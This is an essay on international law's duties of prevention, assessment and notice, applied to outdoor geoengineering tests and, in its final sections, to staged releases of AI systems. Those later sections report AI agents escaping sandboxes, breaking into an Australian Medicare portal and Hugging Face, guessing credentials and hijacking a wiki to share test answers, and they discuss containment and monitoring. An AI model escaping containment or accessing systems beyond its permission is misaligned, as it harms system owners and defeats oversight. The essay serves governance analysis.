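| Responsibility | The test is under the host state's jurisdiction or control | Permit, flight clearance or ship's registration |
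| Risk | The material, amount, place and weather made significant harm foreseeable before the start | A dated screening record, with the calculation behind it |
| Assessment | The risk called for an EIA | An EIA finished before the first release |
| Notice | No notice arrived, although the risk called for it | The notice, the replies and the reasons for the decision |
| Harm, if it wants compensation | Actual damage, and a causal link to the test | The spraying log and monitoring data |

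The International Court of Justice has never set a single standard of proof. In the Corfu Channel case, it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the place where direct proof would have been found, but the inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. In 2015, the Court looked for "convincing evidence" of harm and weighed all the expert reports itself. Photographs of the spray and a wind record might well be enough to show that a test took place and where the plume went.

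The affected state does not have to wait for damage before bringing a claim. An EIA is supposed to influence how the operator designs and runs the project, so a harmless outcome does not make up for a missing one. That is why Costa Rica could lose over its missing EIA although nobody proved that its road had done significant harm. A lawyer for the affected state should argue the missing EIA first, because the Court never reached the question of notice in the road case.

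### Harm hidden in natural variation

The Centre for Future Generations' *Climate Interventions FAQ* describes the duty of prevention as hard to enforce because harm or a risk of harm is difficult to prove. This is right about harm but too pessimistic about risk, which Nicaragua established largely from the road's size, slopes and distance from the water.

Nicaragua's experts estimated that 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes of sediment a year reached the river from the road and its access roads. Costa Rica's figure was 75,000. Both sides' estimates put the river's total load at roughly 13 million tonnes a year. The International Court of Justice rejected Nicaragua's argument that any detrimental effect large enough to measure was significant. The judges also noted that Nicaragua, which has sovereignty over the river, had relied on models without taking direct measurements to support them. The only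 measurements came from a Nicaraguan institute in 2011, before most of the road existed, and in 2012, during construction. They showed that sediment levels varied and that tributaries were a major source, but they did not show a significant effect from the road. One expert found fewer small water animals along the Costa Rican bank, but the judges could not rule out other causes, such as nutrient levels.

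The effect of a small stratospheric test would be even harder to detect. Even if someone sustained the forcing that the Pinatubo formula gives for a tonne of sulphur dioxide, the signal would take more than a trillion years of averaging to equal the natural variation. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), researchers at Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing reflective particles, acknowledge a similar problem with full-scale use. Their paper, *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, cites analyses in which natural regional anomalies exceed the effect of the particles for years to decades.

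Cloud tests are a little easier to study, but a single season is still too short to detect a small loss of rainfall. Suppose the team sprays on 45 days chosen at random out of 90, and the standard deviation of daily rainfall is twice its average. The difference between sprayed and unsprayed days then has an uncertainty of 2 × √(1/45 + 1/45), or about 42 per cent of average rainfall. A real loss of 6 per cent on the sprayed days would be a seventh of that uncertainty. The affected state should still ask for the spraying log, in case the loss is much larger, and immediately start its own measurements upwind and downwind.

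### Declarations and what they deter

In 2010 the Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties, and the remedy was a declaration of that breach. The Court refused Argentina's request that Uruguay dismantle the mill, because Uruguay had broken no substantive obligation and the river treaty did not bar it from building after the negotiation period ended.

Nicaragua got the same remedy for the road. It had asked for an end to continuing breaches, restoration of the area, compensation, and an order against future works without a proper EIA. The International Court of Justice found that the missing assessment was not currently affecting Nicaragua's rights, and that there was no reason to suppose Costa Rica would break the law again. The Court said it expected Costa Rica to keep working to reduce the road's effects.

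The Court awards money when a state proves material damage. Nicaragua had dug channels through Costa Rican soil, and there was no doubt that it had cut down the trees there. In 2018 the Court set the compensation at $378,890.59, including $120,000 for the loss of environmental goods and services.

A declaration causes the losing government some embarrassment and leaves it to pay its own legal fees. That may be enough to make it keep a two-page screening record, which costs almost nothing. It is a weak deterrent to skipping an EIA and a six-month wait when they would make a research team lose its summer. The road case took four years from application to judgment, by which time a team would have published its results. A host state planning further stages has more to lose, because it may need its neighbours' data and goodwill, and a second breach would weaken the presumption of good faith. The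 Court orders guarantees of non-repetition only in special circumstances, and repeated breaches might qualify.

Judges can stop a research programme in some cases. In 2014 the Court found that Japan had not issued its Antarctic whaling permits for purposes of scientific research, as the whaling treaty required, and ordered Japan to revoke them. Japan had broken a substantive rule and the whaling was continuing. A spraying programme that resumed each summer without an EIA would also be continuing, though the breach would be procedural. An affected state could reasonably argue that each new season is a fresh breach and ask for an order to stop spraying until the assessment is done. The two river judgments do not rule this out, because they concerned a mill and a road, not a series of releases that the host state could suspend.

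### Interim orders

The Court can order temporary measures before it decides a case, and it has treated these orders as binding since 2001. The applicant must show that the Court probably has jurisdiction, that the right it claims is plausible, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable damage to that right.

Even an urgent request for a court order can take months. Costa Rica asked the International Court of Justice for an order about the disputed border territory on 18 November 2010 and got one 110 days later, on 8 March 2011. A 90-day spraying season that began on the day of the request would have ended before the order came. Nicaragua then broke the order by digging two more channels and stationing troops in the territory, and Costa Rica had to ask for a second order. The Court declared the breach in 2015 but refused, by twelve votes to four, to make Nicaragua pay the costs of the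 second request.

Complaints about industrial works and missing assessments have been less successful at this stage. In 2006 the Court refused to order Uruguay to suspend work on the mills. In 2013 it refused to order Costa Rica to hand over an EIA for the road, partly because that would have prejudged the case. A very large stratospheric release might meet the condition of irreparable damage, since nobody can retrieve the particles, but a harmless test could not. In 1973 the Court indicated that France should avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and went on testing.

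### Consent to a court's jurisdiction

A state can be sued at the International Court of Justice only if it has consented, through a treaty, a standing declaration or an agreement about the particular dispute. Costa Rica and Nicaragua relied on the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 regional treaty, and on their standing declarations. Roughly 75 states have made such declarations, many with exceptions, and can change them. Japan excluded disputes over living marine resources the year after it lost the whaling case. Israel and the United States withdrew their declarations in the mid-1980s, so a state worried about a Stardust test in either country would probably need another route.

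The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives its parties a binding procedure for most disputes, including a fast one for interim measures. The Law of the Sea Tribunal decided Malaysia's 2003 request for such measures in about five weeks. The procedure would suit a complaint about spraying from a ship, but neither Israel nor the United States has joined the convention. Both are parties to the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which lets either side in a dispute insist on conciliation if the two have not accepted the same binding procedure. The dispute must be about that convention, and the conciliators can only recommend a solution. Espoo's compliance committee deals only with obligations under the Espoo Convention, which neither country has joined.

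If no court is available, the affected state can still protest publicly, withhold its weather data or refuse research flights through its airspace. These responses are lawful even without a finding of breach, as long as they do not violate another agreement.

### Suing on behalf of the climate

A state that cannot point to a risk to its own farms might want to sue to protect the climate system. In its 2025 opinion, the Court held that each state owes all others a duty to protect that system from greenhouse gas emissions, so any state may complain of a breach. An uninjured state can demand that the breach stop and ask for reparation for those injured, but it cannot claim compensation for itself. The Court allowed a suit by such a state in 2022, when it let The Gambia pursue its genocide case against Myanmar although the alleged crimes had not specially affected The Gambia.

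A host state would reply that the opinion was about greenhouse gases, but the affected state has the better argument. The Court derived the duty from the general rule of prevention, and it would be strange if every state could complain about one way of disturbing the climate but not another. No court has decided the point for solar geoengineering.

A state that established its right to complain would still need the other state's consent before the International Court of Justice could hear the case. In a 1995 case between Portugal and Australia over East Timor, the Court treated the right to complain and its own jurisdiction as separate matters. The claimant would also have to show a risk of significant harm to the climate system.

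### Which state must screen Stardust's tests

*Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the company wants governments as customers. Stardust describes large-scale use as premature. In April 2026 it published requirements for a safe system and updated guiding principles, which it called "a voluntary code of conduct", according to E&E News' *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*. In a letter that month, the company promised to disclose what its particles are made of and to open its work to independent validation (Stardust, 2026). It had revealed the particles by late May, according to *Weekly Solar Geoengineering Updates* (18 May) (Geoengineering News, 2026).

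Critics doubted that Stardust was following its own code. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering's *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM* accused it of "conducting outdoor activity without public consultation". In comments to SRM360, Marianna Linz, head of research at Reflective, wrote that contained outdoor experiments were "supposedly beginning this month" although Stardust had shared no specific information about its research. Reflective plans its own stratospheric releases, so she was hardly objecting to outdoor tests in general. Stardust's letter gave no place or date for any outdoor work, so a foreign government could not have learned from it whom to ask.

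Which state must screen a test depends mainly on where it takes place, as with Make Sunsets in Mexico. Stardust's researchers give an address in Ness Ziona, Israel, but a third country would have to screen any test over its territory. The duty would usually fall on the state where the aircraft is registered if the test took place over the high seas. An affected state that does not know the location should write to Israel and the United States together and ask each whether it has authorised a test. If the particles stay inside a container, the host state has little to screen beyond the ordinary hazards of the flight and an accidental leak.

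A voluntary code does not fulfil a government's duty. Pasztor, who contributed to Stardust's earlier code, wrote that it was up to states and others to hold the company to it. Officials should also check the company's safety claims. Waxman and colleagues write of small field experiments that "carry no biological, chemical, environmental, or climatic impacts". That is plausible for a tiny release of a benign material, but officials need the dose and toxicity data to check it. The requirements Waxman and colleagues set out use averages over a month and about 1,000 kilometres. Such averages make sense once winds have mixed the particles, but they can hide a fresh plume. A forcing of 5 watts per square metre over 1,000 square kilometres becomes 0.005 when averaged over a square 1,000 kilometres on each side.

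Three Stardust researchers and a Columbia law professor set out a longer plan in May. Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Policy*, propose four phases of outdoor trials:

1. Minuscule releases test the particles and instruments, under national environmental rules.
2. Two or three states release tagged particles and try to identify one another's in samples from the stratosphere.
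3. More states join, with larger amounts that should stay too small for detectable effects on the climate. One participant deliberately exceeds its allowance, by an amount announced beforehand, to rehearse the response.
4. Governments or international bodies lead tests that may detectably affect the climate.

In the first phase, a state would not satisfy customary law merely by complying with national rules. In the second and third phases, an agreement among the participants would not release them from their duties to non-participating states.

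A public database of measurements can support consultation, but it would not satisfy the duties to notify and consult, contrary to what Yahav and colleagues say. Measurements of particles already in the air come too late for a neighbour to influence the decision.

### Whether other states would notice

In *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) set out to dispel the fear that one country could secretly change another's climate. They conclude that small experiments with negligible effects could easily go unnoticed, but that other states would detect a programme large enough to affect them long before it did. Satellites that already monitor sulphur pollution could detect the plumes, and observers could spot the fleets of aircraft.

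This is good news about large-scale harm. It helps less in judging whether a state followed the required procedure, because the host state should have screened the test before it began, and for a small release other governments will still depend on permits, registers and the press. The satellite method relies on sulphur, so the result may not extend to solid particles like Stardust's, though the aircraft would be just as visible. The result also does not cover sea salt sprayed into low clouds.

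Better instruments may narrow the gap. Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026), in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding*, used simulated observations to study how well a proposed satellite could track very weak releases. Reflective's list of remaining work still includes modelling which releases observers could distinguish from natural variation.

Finding particles also does not show who released them. Winds blend material from different sources within weeks, so Yahav and colleagues suggest building trace elements or isotope ratios into each batch, with a second, confidential signature from the factory. Kushnir and three co-authors, including two Stardust colleagues, argued again for engineered particles on 3 December in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026). Stardust has a commercial interest in tagging, but tagging could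 help an affected state begin its case by linking a sample to a declared programme and so to a host state. An untagged particle would suggest only that somebody outside the scheme had released it. Even with a perfect match, the affected state would face the same difficulty as Nicaragua in proving that the material did significant damage after it crossed the border.

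## Using the same steps for the staged release of AI systems

Companies that develop AI systems also start with small tests and work up to full release. In 2026 several of those tests reached other organisations' computers, some of them abroad. The duties to screen, assess, notify and consult might help governments deal with such incidents, although judges developed these duties in disputes about smoke and rivers. *When Governance Lags* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2026) compares solar geoengineering with AI and two other technologies, but offers the comparison as "orientation rather than prediction" and warns that a solution from one field may not work in another.

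### How developers stage a release

A developer trains a model and then gradually lets more people use it, checking along the way whether it is safe to continue. Many recent models work as agents, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to cut them off from outside computers. A typical sequence follows, though developers skip or combine stages.

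| Stage | Who uses the model | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contained test | Automated runs and a few staff | Yes, if the sandbox holds |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Invited testers, sometimes a government | Yes |
| Limited release | Selected customers | Yes |
| General release | Anyone, through the developer's servers | Yes, but it cannot undo what people have done with the model |
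| Published weights | Anyone with suitable computers | No |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

In the stages proposed for cloud brightening, the early tests are the least risky because they are the smallest. This does not always hold for AI, because developers often test a model before they have added its safeguards. A contained test may therefore involve a more dangerous system than the one the public gets.

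### Whether the duty of prevention covers harm done by computer

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) warns that AI systems capable of causing harm would not stay within one jurisdiction. In *‘Handle with Care’*, Coco and Dias (2024) argue that existing international law already requires states to guard against such harm. They rely partly on the Corfu Channel rule, and they think a government should know that AI can fail in situations its training did not cover.

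They also rely on the duty of prevention, which they would apply to the theft of private data, disinformation campaigns, and a robot test that injures people across a border.

One objection is that the International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles to activities that threaten harm through their physical consequences. Coco and Dias reply that the Commission did so for practical reasons. Its special rapporteur wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to confine the subject to ecological questions. Coco and Dias add that states have in practice recognised some non-physical harm, such as lost revenue and anxiety about nuclear damage. These examples are rather weak, since anxiety about nuclear damage arises from a physical hazard.

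At least one government, Costa Rica, takes the broader view that the duty extends to non-physical harm, including harm done through computer systems. But one government's view does not establish customary law, as Chile's experience in the Silala case shows. *A general obligation of due diligence* (2024) disputes that the Corfu Channel case supports a duty of care that automatically applies to every kind of activity. The legal forum Just Security says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care over AI agents developed or deployed on their territory.

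The objection is strong if an agent only reads or copies data, but it matters less if the agent shuts down a power grid or a hospital's equipment, because people may then suffer physical harm. Even on the broader view, the Court's rule on environmental impact assessments refers to activities that may harm another state's environment, so it does not clearly require a similar study for a risk to computers. A government that makes its AI developers carry out such a study is probably doing more than settled law requires.

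Coco and Dias also write that a state breaches the duty of prevention only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate for it. That view is hard to reconcile with the judgment on Costa Rica's road. If the duty covers AI, a government could breach it by letting a dangerous test go ahead unexamined, even if nothing went wrong.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle, together with the human right to life, obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument is not limited to environmental harm. It would support laws on the most advanced models, but it gives little guidance on whom to notify before a particular test. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle.

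If a duty exists, it falls on governments. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, notes that international law does not directly bind companies. It may be unclear which government is responsible. A balloon rises from one country's territory, but a company based in one country can run an AI agent on servers in a second, and that agent can break into a computer in a third. The state where the servers are has territorial jurisdiction, while the company's home state may be better placed to stop the test. Both states should screen the test until governments agree on a rule for which is responsible.

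### What triggers a duty, and who hears about it

The European Union's AI Act has a numerical threshold, unlike the customary duty of prevention. inno3's *Open source and AI* explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can set the presumption aside or extend the category to other models.

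A common estimate of the amount of computing is:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would cross the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the duty to notify can arise before training ends.

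In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so on paper a developer may refuse access and still release its model.

Some American states have laws that apply after an incident. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical safety incidents".

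| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Who hears about it | Do foreign states hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary duty of prevention | Risk of significant harm to another state | The states at risk | Yes, before the activity |
| Parson and Keith's limits | Modest conditions below 0.000001 watts per square metre; moratorium above 0.01 | Readers of a public register | Through the register |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission | Not directly, though the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk |
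| US framework | The most advanced models, before release | The US government | No known requirement |
| Laws of the three American states | More than 50 deaths or injuries, 1 billion dollars in damage, or deception that materially increases catastrophic risk | State authorities | No known requirement |

The American state laws set a far higher threshold than significant harm. Ruining 10 million dollars' worth of crops in a neighbouring country would almost certainly count as significant harm, but it is one per cent of the damage those laws require. *Media Monitor* reports criticism that the laws overlook smaller incidents that could be precursors of something worse.

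The EU's threshold has the opposite weakness. It applies early, but to the model rather than to any test. The Commission learns that a large model exists, but may not learn that an agent built on it is about to go online. Unlike customary law, the rule does require American developers to notify a foreign authority directly if they want to sell in the EU. A country with a smaller market has less leverage to require this.

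Developers sometimes notify foreign authorities voluntarily. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Someone had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, the agent turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that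 it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
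| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its website | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard by about this date | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the agent reached four Australian government systems in all. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

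Giving notice before the test would have been difficult because nobody had chosen Australia as a target, so OpenAI could not have written to the Australian government in May. Screening would have been more useful, because an official could have asked what an agent without the usual safeguards might do to the websites it visited. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of past runs. Like Costa Rica's late studies of its road, that review covered what had already happened and could not replace a prior assessment.

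Once OpenAI knew about the breach, it knew which country to tell. Article 17 of the Commission's 2001 articles requires a host state to notify affected states of an emergency without delay and by the quickest means available. A breach that did so little damage may not be an emergency under Article 17, but the procedure suits AI incidents well. Following it would have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email.

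This works only if the host state knows about the incident. *Media Monitor* reports that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose its agents' attacks on other websites, and the same may be true of the Medicare breach. If so, the American government was in the same position as Mexico was with Make Sunsets, since it could not pass on a report that no law required anyone to make. If the Court's reasoning about the pulp mill companies applies, OpenAI's email would not have counted as notice from the United States.

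The Australian government also lost nine days. Countries could reduce such delays by naming an office that receives reports of AI incidents at any hour. The agreement between Canada and the United States on weather modification is a fair model, but it allows five days for passing on a report, and the deadline for a break-in should be one day.

### Tests and the AI Act's research exemption

The European dispute concerns other incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. Anthropic reported that a model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules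 Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) adds that a Google model entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

In October the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Its requests to leading developers cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

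The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, quotes it as excluding "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) thinks the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

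The Commission could try several arguments against applying the exemption. Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real computers. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, which *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes as temporary tests with human participants and official approval. An escape from a sandbox does not fit this description well.

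A better argument is that the developer had already put the model into service internally. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies that models they never release may still fall under the Act. This argument is stronger for a model that engineers use every day than for one that is still being evaluated.

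The Commission could also argue that the developer had failed to assess the risks of a model it already sold. This argument would work if the escaped agent ran on that model or a close variant. For a wholly new model in its first tests, the wording of Article 2(8) favours the companies. The duty to give notice of a large model can arise before release, so the Act applies to some of the development phase, but this does not make every incident in that phase reportable.

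The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December and said it was still assessing the companies' replies. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could begin that month or in January, and that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

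The biodiversity convention's research exception would be a better model for AI than Article 2(8), because it requires a controlled setting and a prior assessment. A similar exemption for AI would end once an agent left its sandbox, and a developer that had not tested the sandbox would not qualify for it.

### Fitting the four steps to AI tests

Screening suits AI tests best because it takes little effort, can be done before every new kind of test, and does not require knowing which country might be harmed. The screening record could list what the agent can do and connect to, which safeguards are missing, and who can stop the agent.

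A fuller assessment also makes sense if the agent could do serious damage outside the sandbox. But there is no formula like the Pinatubo one for converting the number of operations used to train a model into the chance that it will break into a hospital's computer systems. Better training methods can make a small model more capable than an older, larger one, and a model may do better when it has more time or better tools. The assessment therefore has to rely on tests of the model itself, and those tests also need containment.

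A plume from an outdoor test thins out as it travels, but an AI agent can do as much damage to a computer 10,000 kilometres away as to one next door. In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site to share test answers, according to *Media Monitor*. A test involving one agent can therefore affect a foreign country without affecting any of the countries in between.

Notifying every government before each routine test would achieve little, because a developer may run thousands of tests a week and the notices would soon go unread. Notice makes more sense before a limited or general release, if evaluations show that the model can find weaknesses in widely used software. Other countries would then have time to repair their systems. Developers release models several times a year, so the six months that the Commission's 2001 articles allow for a reply would be hard to fit between releases,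 but 30 days might be enough for the most urgent repairs.

Giving other states a detailed account of how an AI agent entered a server could help criminals enter similar ones. Sharing data from a cloud test, such as wind records, seldom creates such a risk. The security exception in the 2001 articles could cover the technical details of an AI incident. The developer could give them only to the owner of the affected system and the national cybersecurity agency, and publish a summary after the repair. The risk of misuse would justify keeping the method secret for a few weeks, but not concealing the breach.

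Consultation is most valuable before a developer publishes a model's weights, because a government cannot recall them from computers in other countries. It can still order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers. Sulphur droplets leave the stratosphere in about a year, but people can keep and share copies of a model indefinitely. As with outdoor tests, the host state should therefore answer affected states' objections in writing before it allows publication.

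Compensation is less developed than prevention in both fields. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) outlines a global system of accountability and compensation for cross-border AI harm, but acknowledges that rivalry between states makes cooperation difficult. Harm by an AI agent may be easier to prove than a loss of rain from a geoengineering test, because the agent leaves logs. But the developer usually holds those logs, so an affected state would need a right to see them.

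### What a size limit would have to measure

The EU's computing threshold works roughly like a limit on the mass of material an operator owns. Regulators can use it to identify developers that need attention, but not to judge whether a particular test is safe, because the same model crosses the threshold whether it runs on an isolated computer or has an open internet connection and a list of passwords.

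A limit for AI tests would have to combine several measurements:

- **Capability.** Evaluators would measure what the model can do without its safeguards, such as breaking into a realistic company network.
- **Access.** Officials would count the routes to outside computers, including web browsing, passwords and software that other companies maintain.
- **Containment.** The developer would show how the sandbox held up when a model of similar ability tried to escape.
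- **Amount of activity.** The limit would cover the number of copies and runs in the whole programme.

These correspond fairly closely to the nature, magnitude and context of an outdoor test. As with those factors, adding them into a single score would be a mistake, because a weak model with open internet access may be harmless, while a strong one may find a route nobody knew existed.

The last measurement matters because of how many tests developers run. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of breaking into an outside computer. An official could reasonably exempt a single run. But if the developer carries out a billion runs, the expected number of break-ins is ten. A limit applied to each run separately would therefore exempt a programme that is almost certain to cause at least one break-in. Developers would have to count related runs together, as geoengineering researchers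 should do with related releases.

Monitoring can reduce the damage only if someone sees the warning in time. Küsters points out that being able to detect a problem in one run is different from raising an alarm across millions. A regulator could therefore make any exemption depend on how quickly the developer can notice an escape and stop the run. The Medicare test would have failed this condition because OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach.
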